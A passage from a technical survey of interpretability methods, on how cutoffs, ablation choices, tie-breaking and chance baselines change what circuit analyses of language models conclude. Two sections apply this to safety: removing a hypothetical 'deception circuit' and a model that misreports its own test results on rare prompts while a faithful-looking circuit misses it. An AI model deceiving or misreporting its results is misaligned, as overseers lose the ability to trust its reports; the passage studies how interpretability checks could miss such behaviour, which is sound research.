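S_P = { c : (number of prompts i for which c is in Cᵢ) / n ≥ P }

where c is a component and n is the number of prompts.

Suppose that four prompts rank five components, from highest score to lowest, as ABCDE, ACBDE, ABDCE and CABDE. The common circuit depends on how many components the analyst keeps for each prompt and on P:

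| Kept per prompt | P | Common circuit | Average share of a per-prompt circuit it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | A, B, C | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | A | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | A, B, C | 92% |
| 3 | 100% | A, B | 67% |

C belongs to the common circuit in two of the four rows, although the rankings are the same in all of them. Whether C is "part of the mechanism" therefore depends on the analyst's choice of both cutoffs. B and C have the same average rank, 2.5, but B always comes second or third, while C comes first on one prompt and fourth on another. A strict sharing percentage favours components that are moderately important everywhere over those that are very important on some prompts. If the fourth prompt represents a rarer kind of case that the model handles mainly through C, a description without C would be wrong about those cases.

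A lenient percentage creates a different problem, because the common circuit can be larger than any single prompt's circuit. In the first row, it has three components, but no prompt's circuit has more than two. The common circuit can be up to 1/P times as large as a single prompt's circuit, so at P = 50% it may combine two alternative routes that the model never uses together.

Some facts about the example don't depend on the settings. A is in all four common circuits, and C is among the top three components on three of the four prompts. If analysts report these frequencies, readers can apply their own sharing percentage.

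### How much prompts have in common

The last column of the table shows what Li and Subramani call reuse. They calculated it in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They varied both K and P, with P ranging from 50% to 100%, and repeated the analysis for individual neurons, which outnumber attention heads and MLP blocks by a factor of roughly 300 to 1,000.

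Using the attribution method EAP-IG at K = 10% and P = 50%, the common circuit of heads and MLP blocks covered a median of 88.6% of each per-prompt circuit. Mean reuse was 60.8% at P = 85% and 38.5% at P = 100%. For neurons, median reuse was only 3.9% at P = 50% and effectively zero by P = 85%. A second attribution method, relevance patching, gave medians at P = 50% of 78.4% for heads and MLP blocks and 4.5% for neurons.

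Even 3.9% reuse is well above chance. If each per-prompt circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, a given neuron would appear in about 10% of the 1,000 circuits, give or take a percentage point. Practically none would reach 50%, so reuse would be practically zero. The few neurons that do recur also affect the models' accuracy. Ablating them removed about half of the original accuracy, beyond what ablating a random set of the same size removed. At P = 85%, the corresponding drop was only 5% to 19%. An analyst who had used only the stricter value could have concluded that these tasks have no neuron-level circuit worth studying.

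Li and Subramani's main setting, P = 50%, avoids that mistake because some neurons still recur, but it was also the most lenient value they tested. The 88.6% is therefore near the top of the range for heads and MLP blocks at that circuit size.

The sharing rule can also discard the part of the computation that produces the answer. Li and Subramani repeated their analysis on one model, Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. For indirect object identification, 256 features passed the 50% rule. Ablating all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features instead reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ from prompt to prompt.

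### Do different tasks have different circuits?

High reuse doesn't make a circuit specific to its task. Under EAP-IG, ablating the heads and MLP blocks in a task's circuit hurt performance on that task barely more than ablating those in another task's circuit, while neuron circuits were much more specific. Under relevance patching, this difference in damage, which Li and Subramani call the specificity gap, was 5.4 percentage points for heads and MLP blocks and 26.8 for neurons.

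The gap averaged 5.4 points, but it was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three. Anyone who studied only the Gemma models with relevance patching might reasonably have reported moderately specific circuits.

Under EAP-IG, the same Gemma models show how a cutoff can create overlap between tasks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. At K = 10%, each per-prompt circuit contains 24 of these 234 components, and on average between 20 and 24 of them are MLP blocks, depending on the task. At this cutoff, any two tasks' common circuits in the two Gemma models had a Jaccard overlap between 0.62 and 1, and those for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. The tasks appear to "share a circuit" mostly because MLP blocks score higher than attention heads and the cutoff is close to the number of MLP blocks. The overlap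 was lower at K = 5%, where only some of the MLP blocks fit in a circuit, and at K = 20%, where attention heads fill many of the places.

For neurons, the gap shrank as circuits grew, from 29.4 points at K = 10% to 18.1 at K = 30% under EAP-IG, and from 26.8 to 14.8 under relevance patching. For heads and MLP blocks, circuits were not specific in most cases at K = 5% and above, but at K = 1% the addition circuit was specific in most models.

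The overlap between different tasks' circuits was less stable. Under relevance patching, mean component-level overlap fell from about 0.38 at P = 50% to nearly zero at P = 100%, largely because the circuits shrank. Under EAP-IG, the overlap stayed substantial across the same range. A researcher using relevance patching could therefore report either shared or separate circuits by changing only P.

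A cutoff can also change which tasks appear most closely related. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) searched the language model Gemma-9B for small sets of attention heads that support three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a sum is correct, and whether the answer to a word problem is correct. They ran the search 20 times per task and compared the heads selected most often. At a selection threshold of 50%, grammar and arithmetic overlapped by about 20%, more than arithmetic and word problems. At 75%, arithmetic and word problems had the larger overlap, about 10% compared with 9%.

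Chowdhary and colleagues infer that some pairs of tasks share many weakly involved heads, while others share a few important ones. This is possible, but a lead of one percentage point is weak evidence for it. With 20 runs, a selection frequency near 75% has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so a new set of runs could easily move several heads across the threshold. The fall from 20% to 9% for grammar and arithmetic is larger, but smaller sets also overlap less by chance, and the comparison has no baseline for chance overlap. It is safer to conclude that the threshold affects the ranking of task pairs, and that neither ranking alone establishes which tasks are related.

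### What happens when scores are tied

Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary model with a sparse one. Both models had 1,024 attention heads and predicted the next step in short logical proofs. A head's score was the number of selected connections passing through it. Because these scores are whole numbers, many heads tied, and the code broke ties by position in the list of heads.

With that rule, the two models' top ten heads had a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.666 on problems both solved. When Sheng and Fu broke ties between heads at random, without changing the circuits or scores, the overlap fell to 0.028. On a second set of problems, it fell from 0.554 to 0.027.

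A significance test did not reveal the problem, because it tested against random selection and the tie-breaking rule was not random. Sheng and Fu compared the overlap of 0.666 with the overlap between random sets drawn from the 31 heads that had appeared in any of the top tens. The random sets had a mean overlap of 0.199, and fewer than one in a thousand draws matched 0.666. Sheng and Fu also found head overlaps as high as 0.95 between models from different training runs. They used the same fixed rule there, so those figures need the same check.

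A separate scoring method that produced no ties at the cutoff gave an overlap of 0.00585, close to the 0.00534 expected from choosing ten of all 1,024 heads at random. This supports the conclusion that the two models do not rely on the same numbered heads. It doesn't show that they work differently, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, and two separately trained models could carry out the same computation in differently numbered heads.

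### How much overlap to expect by chance

The simplest chance baseline assumes that each circuit is a random selection from the same pool. If the pool has N items and the circuits contain a and b of them, the number they share follows a hypergeometric distribution. The probability of sharing exactly x items is

(a choose x) × (N − a choose b − x) / (N choose b)

and the average number shared is m = ab/N. The Jaccard overlap to expect is therefore about m/(a + b − m).

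The choice of pool greatly changes the overlap expected by chance. For two sets of ten heads, it is about 0.2 with Sheng and Fu's pool of 31 heads and about 0.005 with all 1,024. A comparison within the smaller pool tests whether the models rank the candidate heads similarly, while a comparison across all heads tests whether they agree on which heads matter at all.

A baseline can also account for some items being likely to score highly in any circuit. Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections in the two models and found an overlap of 0.163. Uniform random selection gave 0.126, and the difference was significant at the conventional threshold (p = 0.04). When they made high-scoring groups more likely to be drawn, the baseline rose to 0.155, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.32). Two analysts with the same data could therefore disagree about whether the models share structure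 just because they chose different baselines.

A high overlap can mean little for the same reason. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same sparse model, the top ten groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but there were so few candidate groups that random selection would have given 0.75 to 0.77. The extraction was more repeatable than the overlap suggests, since the two runs ranked the groups much more similarly than chance would predict. The overlap didn't reflect this because nearly all the candidates made the top ten.

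### Shared components with different connections

Two circuits can use many of the same components but connect them differently. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for pairs of circuits that performed the same task but shared as few edges as possible. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. They required each circuit to work with every other edge set to zero, which is stricter than substituting activations from another prompt. They call circuits that pass this test sheaves.

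Two circuits for indirect object identification, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Across nine tasks, the edge overlap ranged from 4.1% to 7.5%, except on completing Python documentation, where it was 11.0%. The overlap in components was much higher, from 49.0% to 93.0%.

The gap arises because a component counts as present if even one of its edges is in the circuit. Each circuit for indirect object identification kept less than 4% of the model's edges, but those edges touched about 70% of its components. The observed component overlap of 64.2% is only modestly higher than the roughly 54% expected from two random selections of that many components. The same circuits might therefore seem largely the same if compared only by components, but almost unrelated if compared only by edges.

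Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% edge overlap as close to chance, but the 96 shared edges are about twice the 46 expected under the hypergeometric formula. Although both counts are small, the standard deviation is only about 6.5 edges, so the observed overlap is more than seven standard deviations above the expected one, even though the search was penalised for sharing edges. Part of the excess may come from the requirement that a circuit connect the input to the output, which limits the available routes.

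| Comparison | Observed overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: edges | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| Chen and colleagues: components | 0.642 | 0.54 |
| Sheng and Fu: connection groups, two models | 0.163 | 0.126 or 0.155 |
| Sheng and Fu: connection groups, same sparse model twice | 0.78–0.80 | 0.75–0.77 |

The penalty also affects how to interpret the low overlap. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits with an edge overlap of 18.5% on indirect object identification and 26.4% on BLiMP, a collection of grammar tests. At the average circuit size in those runs, the overlap expected by chance is less than 2%. The experiment with the penalty therefore demonstrates that very different circuits for the same task exist, but not how different two circuits will be when the search isn't designed to make them differ.

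Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit for indirect object identification, only 11 appeared in all 20. The researchers treat this as evidence against a common core. But requiring an edge to appear in every run sets the sharing percentage at 100%, the strictest possible cutoff, and random circuits of this size would share no edges. The 11 edges alone also achieved over 90% accuracy on the task, which is hard to reconcile with the circuits having nothing important in common.

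Their stronger argument is that the model can work without this core. They reduced the 11 edges to three that still achieved 86.7% accuracy. When they excluded these three from the search, it no longer found circuits above 80% accuracy on the whole task. But when they split the prompts into two groups by the order of the names, the search found working circuits for each group without the three edges. Whether the model needs the core therefore depends on how broadly the analyst defines the task. The three edges also form a path through head 10.7, one of the "negative" heads that normally push against the right answer, so the edges' accuracy with everything else set to zero may be a poor guide to what the intact model does.

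Besides counting shared parts, researchers can test whether one task's circuit can perform another task. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) used both methods on ten tasks in five models. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as grammatical agreement, and five tested its uses, such as reasoning or recalling facts. The circuits for the formal tasks overlapped little with one another, which suggested that they had no common mechanism, but they performed other formal tasks better than functional ones. Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks may share mechanisms even though the overlap in parts does not reveal a unified one.

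### What removing a "deception circuit" would require

None of these experiments involved deception, but they bear on any proposal to make a model safer by removing the components it uses to deceive. Suppose researchers find 20 components that recur on 90% of deceptive prompts, and ablating them stops the deception. If the components resemble those in the Gemma circuits, most are MLP blocks that the model also uses for addition and science questions. The deception may have stopped because the model could no longer do much of anything. Components could recur this often whether or not they were specific to deception, so researchers would need a separate test of specificity before claiming that the circuit can be removed without side effects.

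A large specificity gap would not rule out side effects either. The gap compares how ablating different circuits affects one task, whereas a side effect is the damage that ablating one circuit does to other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found neuron circuits that were clearly specific by their measure. Ablating a task's own circuit removed 55% to 72% of accuracy on the colour questions and both sets of science questions, and all of it on addition. But ablating another task's circuit still removed 26% to 31% of accuracy on these four tasks, on average. A developer would need to report those losses directly, for abilities that the model's users depend on.

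More selective removal is possible in at least some small models. In a sparse model, Sheng and Fu ablated the parts of each compound-proof circuit that were absent from the circuits for the corresponding simple proofs. Accuracy on the five compound tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, while accuracy on the simple tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. In the ordinary model, the same procedure had no effect on two of the five compound tasks. The procedure also protected the simple tasks by sparing every component in their circuits, so the result does not show that unrelated abilities would survive.

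The sharing percentage P creates a trade-off for such interventions. With a high P, researchers remove only what nearly all the deceptive prompts have in common, which may be only the model's representation of the test format. The model could then continue to deceive through components that vary from prompt to prompt, just as Gemma still found the right name after losing all 256 shared features. With a low P, researchers remove more of these varying components, but also more components that other tasks may need. Testing on new deceptive prompts would detect remaining deception, and testing on unrelated tasks would detect damage to other abilities.

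Li and Subramani caution that their results apply less directly to methods that adjust a direction in the model's activations and leave the components in place. Such methods could in principle change one use of an MLP block without disabling the others, but they would need their own tests for side effects.

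## How faithful must a circuit be before it is accepted?

Before accepting a circuit, researchers need to set a minimum score for its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the model's behaviour with everything else ablated. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) took the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85 for two of their extraction methods, but they could as easily have defended 0.9. The score also depends on what researchers put in place of the ablated activations, and changing this lowers one well-known circuit's score by a third.

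### Two measures of faithfulness

The most common measure is normalised recovery:

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average task score, usually the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and a wrong one. The full model scores m(M), and the circuit with everything else ablated scores m(C). The baseline, m(∅), is the score when the circuit is ablated too. F is 1 when the circuit matches the model's average and 0 when it does no better than the baseline. It exceeds 1 if, on average, the circuit scores the right answer further above the wrong one than the model does.

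The alternative is the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's probabilities for the next token:

D(p_M ‖ p_C) = Σ p_M(t) × log(p_M(t) / p_C(t))

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. Bayat Makou and colleagues compute it at the last position of the prompt. The divergence has no upper limit and no baseline, so "at least 90%" has no direct counterpart.

A circuit can score perfectly on F and poorly on KL divergence. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 60% and "John" 20%, while the circuit gives them 6% and 2%. The logit difference is the same, so F is 1. But the circuit would usually continue the sentence with some other word, and the KL divergence is about 1.5 if the other words keep their relative probabilities. F is therefore adequate for claims about how the model chooses between two names, but not about everything it might write.

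### How the same circuit can pass and fail

Suppose a circuit must reach F = 0.9, the full model's logit difference is 4, and the circuit alone gets 3.5. If researchers replace the other activations with averages (mean ablation), the baseline (the fully ablated model's logit difference) is 0. F is then 3.5/4 = 0.875, and the circuit fails. If they instead use activations from a prompt with the opposite answer (resample ablation), the fully ablated model gives the wrong answer a logit 4 higher than the right one, so the baseline is −4. F is then (3.5 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.94, and the circuit passes with the same output.

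In real tests, ablating the rest of the model also changes the circuit's output, because the circuit's components receive input from the ablated parts. Zhang and colleagues scored eight circuits for two tasks, indirect object identification and Python documentation ("docstring"). They used mean ablation, resample ablation, and optimal ablation, which replaces the ablated values with constants trained to bring the output close to the full model's. The Edge Pruning method learns which edges to keep.

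| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, manual (26 heads) | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| Indirect object, ACDC (402 edges) | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Indirect object, EAP-IG (6,498 edges) | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Indirect object, Edge Pruning (about 260 edges) | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Docstring, manual (8 heads) | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, ACDC (129 edges) | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
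| Docstring, ACDC (52 edges) | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG (500 edges) | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

At a cutoff of 0.9, two of the eight circuits pass under all three ablations, and the other six pass or fail depending on the ablation. At 0.85, four pass under all three. Resampling lowers the score of the manual docstring circuit but raises that of the 129-edge one, so it isn't simply the stricter test.

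The Edge Pruning circuit passes every test, but under mean ablation its preference for the right name is about 50% stronger than the model's. If F had to be within 0.1 of 1, only the EAP-IG circuit for indirect objects would pass all three tests, and it is by far the largest of the eight circuits.

The manual circuit's score probably falls from 0.956 to 0.644 because the circuit itself performs worse when the rest of the model is processing other names, not because the baseline changes. The altered prompts for this task contain three unrelated names, so the fully ablated model is unlikely to favour either of the original two under mean or resample ablation.

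### Six choices behind one number

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a circuit's measured faithfulness depends on how the ablation is done. They listed the choices that define an ablation and re-tested published circuits while varying those choices.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | attention heads and MLP blocks, neurons, sparse features |
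| What to ablate | a component's whole output, single edges, whole paths |
| Replacement value | zero, an average, another prompt's value, noise |
| Token positions | all of them, or only those that the circuit leaves out |
| Direction | disrupt a normal run, or restore normal activations in an altered one |
| Which set | the circuit, or everything outside it |

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same six choices about how to measure faithfulness. The manual circuit for identifying indirect objects became well known partly because it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. The original researchers got that figure by replacing the outputs of whole attention heads with averages at specific token positions. Resampling instead of averaging gave systematically lower scores, as did ablating at every position. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the median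 score well above 100%.

The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, and it was higher when the names came in one order than in the other. The order of the arithmetic made a substantial difference too. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the percentages for each prompt (75% and 200%) gives 137.5%. The 87% came from the first method, and the second would have given a considerably higher figure.

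The most extreme change came from a circuit for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced mean ablation with resample ablation, the share of correct answers fell to zero, well below the 33% expected from guessing. The altered prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so the resampled activations push the model towards a particular wrong answer. This result doesn't refute the researchers who found the circuit, because they were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found everything needed to state it. Removing the circuit from the intact model destroyed performance under both ablations, which supports their claim about where the recall happens.

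Circuits can also fail in the opposite direction. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used altered-prompt activations to find and test docstring circuits in newer models. When tested with mean ablation instead, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Among circuits from the unmodified models, those whose scores held up when the ablation changed generally kept most of the model's edges. This suggests a trade-off between making a circuit small and making its score robust.

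### Does each ablation answer a different question?

One could reply that the choice of ablation isn't arbitrary, because it depends on the claim being tested. Miller and colleagues accept much of this argument. Replacing activations with their average over the task's prompts preserves whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. Replacing them with zeros removes that information too. Researchers should therefore use zeros if they want the circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, and averages if they take that mechanism for granted.

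A transformer compiled from a known program gives the clearest support for this reply. The program computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one edge in the model carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling that edge changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros breaks the computation. Conmy and colleagues counted the edge as part of the true circuit but mostly searched with resampling, and their algorithms appeared to miss it. When Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the true circuit, and tested single edges throughout, all three algorithms recovered that circuit perfectly.

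The reply works less well for the choice between mean ablation and resampling, which both keep what is constant across the task and remove what varies. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that there often isn't a clearly correct method. Mean ablation fits the claim that these components can produce the answer unaided, and resampling fits the claim that they can do so against opposing evidence, but published circuit claims are rarely that specific.

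Practicality also influences which test researchers choose. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) relies on mean ablation, although causal scrubbing is stricter. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace each activation with one from any input that their explanation treats as equivalent. In early attempts, meeting just one of the method's two conditions proved much harder than passing mean ablation. The paper calls its circuits "by no means maximally faithful".

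### What an average can hide

A circuit that recovers 10% of the logit difference on half the prompts and 170% on the other half averages 90%. Miller and colleagues found similarly wide variation in the circuit for indirect objects. Recovery varied by up to 50 percentage points across the middle half of the prompts and reached tens of thousands of per cent on a few. The most extreme values probably come from prompts on which the model barely distinguishes the two names, as with the error measure that Wu and colleagues examined. Such prompts can't explain the spread in the middle half as easily.

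Zhang and colleagues avoided the division by counting how often the circuit and the model choose the same answer, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit matched the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Random guessing between the two candidate names would have matched about half of the model's errors. The circuit matched fewer because it nearly always gave the right answer, even when the model did not.

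The model made only 225 errors on 26,000 held-out prompts. At that rate, the circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts while failing to match about 85% of the model's errors. Under resampling, where the circuit fails a 90% rule, it matched 40.6% of the errors. That isn't clearly an improvement, because it also changed 8.8% of the correct answers, and a circuit that errs more often will match more errors by chance.

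Circuits may preserve a model's errors less often than its correct answers because the errors are close calls that any small disturbance would flip. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with correct answers that the model chose by equally narrow margins. On some science questions, the gap disappeared. For Llama-3.1 8B at 2% of edges, the circuit preserved 46.7% of the close correct answers and 54.9% of the errors. On the indirect-object task, the gap remained in every configuration. The docstring circuit from EAP-IG had no such gap under mean or resample ablation, but had a gap of 29.9 percentage points under optimal ablation. Under mean ablation, it matched 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers, even though its F of 0.651 was the lowest of the eight for that ablation.

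### Testing circuits against chance

Another way to judge a circuit is to compare it with random ones. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces statistical tests for three things expected of a circuit: that it preserves the model's performance, that the behaviour is located in it, and that it has no unnecessary edges.

The strict version of the first is equivalence. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's on a random prompt, the circuit passes unless the data contradict

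|P(Δ > 0) − ½| < ε

With ε = 0.1, the circuit should beat the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. To test the second expectation, Shi and colleagues remove the circuit and check whether the remaining model's score is statistically independent of the full model's. To test the third, they add a random path to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of its new edges. An original edge is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing the new edge.

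| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

All four circuits from trained models fail the equivalence test, but they could still be highly faithful. The test would reject a circuit that recovered 99% of the model's score on every prompt, because it would always score below the model, yet accept one that recovered nothing on half the prompts and 200% on the rest. The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, without losing faithfulness.

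The circuits did much better under more lenient tests. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits with 30% of the edges. This is strong evidence that the circuits are not arbitrary subsets. Beating random circuits of the same size is much easier. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of equal size, and every circuit beat all 100.

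The results of tests that remove a circuit also depend on what the removal is compared with. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random set of edges from outside that circuit. When Shi and colleagues drew the random sets from the whole model instead, the docstring circuit no longer passed. When ablation replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, ablating the entire model did less harm on two tasks than ablating only the circuit, but this pattern disappeared when the replacements were zeros.

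Removal can also understate a component's role, because other components may take over. In GPT-2 small, backup heads start copying names when researchers disable the heads that normally do so. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 0.14 from removing the main heads and 0.74 from removing the backups. When they stopped later components from compensating, the effect was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

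The choice of ablation can matter much less when the task is to find backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by how likely they are to be backups. Its ranking scored between 0.941 and 0.974 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) whether the ablation used zero, an average, a resampled value or random noise. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored 0.603 to 0.753.

The hypothesis tests also have cutoffs. Shi and colleagues set the significance level at 0.05 and required the circuit to beat 90% of the random circuits it was compared with. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data don't show a problem, so passing is easier with a small sample. The researchers did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which uses a related test, notes that rejecting the null hypothesis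 does not establish minimality or uniqueness.

### Scoring every circuit size at once

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025) so that nobody has to pick one circuit size. As Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, entrants submit a score for every edge, or a series of circuits containing from 0.1% to 50% of the model. The benchmark then computes F at each size k and combines the results in two ways:

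CPR = ∫ F(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − F(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are both integrals from 0 to 1. CPR is higher when circuits do the task well. CMD is lower when circuits behave like the model, and 0 is perfect.

A competition in 2025 drew three teams with eight methods for finding circuits. These are some of the results for indirect object identification:

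| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CPR, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP with averages | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| EAP with altered prompts | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Ensemble of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Edge selection by stable sign | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

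Random selection had a CMD of 0.75 in GPT-2 and 0.72 in Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner" and that the best method seems to depend on the metric. For example, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that their ensemble raised the average CPR over three settings from EAP-IG's 1.59 to 1.83 but left CMD at 0.03. A CPR above 1 means that the circuits, on average, prefer the right answer more strongly than the model does, so the increase is not an improvement for someone who wants to explain the model.

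Integrating over circuit size removes the size cutoff but leaves the other choices in place. The competition used activations from altered prompts to evaluate every entry, which may be why EAP did so much worse in GPT-2 when it used average activations to find the circuit. The benchmark also focuses on tasks that a model gets right at least 75% of the time, so its scores are less informative about how circuits handle failure.

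Researchers also choose how much weight to give each circuit size. On MIB's linear scale, going from 1% to 2% of the model counts as much as going from 50% to 51%, where almost any ranking has already recovered the behaviour. A CMD of 0.03 could mean that circuits recover none of the behaviour below 3% of the edges and match the model perfectly above that, or that they are off by 3% at every size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight. In one comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, one method's circuits recovered the behaviour at small sizes, while another's recovered it only at larger sizes and then overshot. Both MIB scores rated the second method higher, while the logarithmic score rated the first higher.

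The sign of a component's effect also complicates faithfulness scores. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding components that work against the answer. Including them lowers F, at least until the circuit is large enough to contain what they oppose. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) selects edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so its CPR and CMD results describe different series of circuits.

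Newer methods have still improved on the baselines. *When Attribution Patching Lies* corrects attribution patching for curvature, and its method beat EAP and EAP-IG on both scores in five of six settings. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported that one untuned run of their method beat a recent competitor's published circuits on CMD and on two measures of the effect of removing the circuit. An advantage on both CPR and CMD is more convincing than an advantage on one, because a circuit that overshoots the model gets a higher CPR but a worse CMD.

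### What a passed cutoff supports in a safety argument

Suppose a developer finds a circuit for how a model reports its own test results, sees nothing deceptive in it, and argues that the model reports honestly. The circuit has passed a 90% faithfulness threshold, but that only supports a claim about average behaviour on the developer's prompts under one ablation. The missing 10% could be a slight, harmless weakening on every prompt, or it could be concentrated in a few cases.

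A circuit with a higher score can still miss the behaviour that the developer is worried about. Suppose the model misreports on one prompt in 1,000, with a logit difference of −4 on that prompt and +4 on the others, while the circuit gives +4 on all of them. With a baseline of 0, F is 4/3.992, or 1.002, so the circuit passes almost any cutoff even though it never misreports.

Zhang and colleagues' results on ordinary mistakes show that a real circuit can fail in this way. They searched for parts of GPT-2 small that the manual circuit had left out, and added 63 pairs of a head and a token position. On the held-out prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Much of what caused the errors could therefore be found in the model, but nobody had a reason to look for it when faithfulness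 was 0.956.

One way to find such gaps is to search for the inputs on which a circuit does worst. In one of the worst docstring cases in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), the model correctly predicted the variable name "node", but the circuit predicted "file", which appeared only in the prompt that supplied the replacement activations. A circuit can also score badly while giving the same answer as the model. In the worst Greater-Than case, both predicted 95.

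If the developer already has examples of the rare behaviour, it can report separately how often the circuit matches the model on them. To show with 95% confidence that the circuit misses fewer than 5% of such cases, the developer would need about 60 examples, and the circuit would have to reproduce every one. If the behaviour occurs once in 1,000 ordinary prompts, collecting 60 examples takes about 60,000 prompts. Eliciting the behaviour deliberately would be quicker, but the model might then produce it through a different mechanism.

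## How do sparse autoencoder settings decide which features exist?

Sparse autoencoder features exist only because researchers train a second network to produce them, and the training settings influence which features it produces. A cutoff in circuit discovery, by contrast, only determines which of the attention heads and neurons already in the model to include.

### Where the settings enter

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x and computes

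h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Here h has one entry per feature, x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and the W's and b's are numbers learned in training. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction, which is what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. In the original design, σ replaces negative entries with zero (a rule known as ReLU), and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hᵢ

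Newer designs change σ to control how many features are active. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) compares several of them. TopK keeps the k largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps an average of k entries per token across a batch, so some tokens get more than k active features and others fewer. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and zeroes any entry below it.

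These rules can disagree about whether a feature is on. Suppose five features have values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3 before σ acts on them. ReLU leaves four of them on, JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.3 leaves three, and TopK with k = 2 leaves two. Under TopK, the second feature would switch off if the third rose to 0.6, as with top-k selection of edges. Researchers often add another activation cutoff later, as Anthropic did when it chose which transcripts to read.

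Another setting, dictionary size, limits how many features the autoencoder can learn. Comparing two dictionaries also requires a rule for when two features count as the same. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A common cutoff is 0.7, which allows the directions to be up to about 45 degrees apart.

### How a broad feature splits

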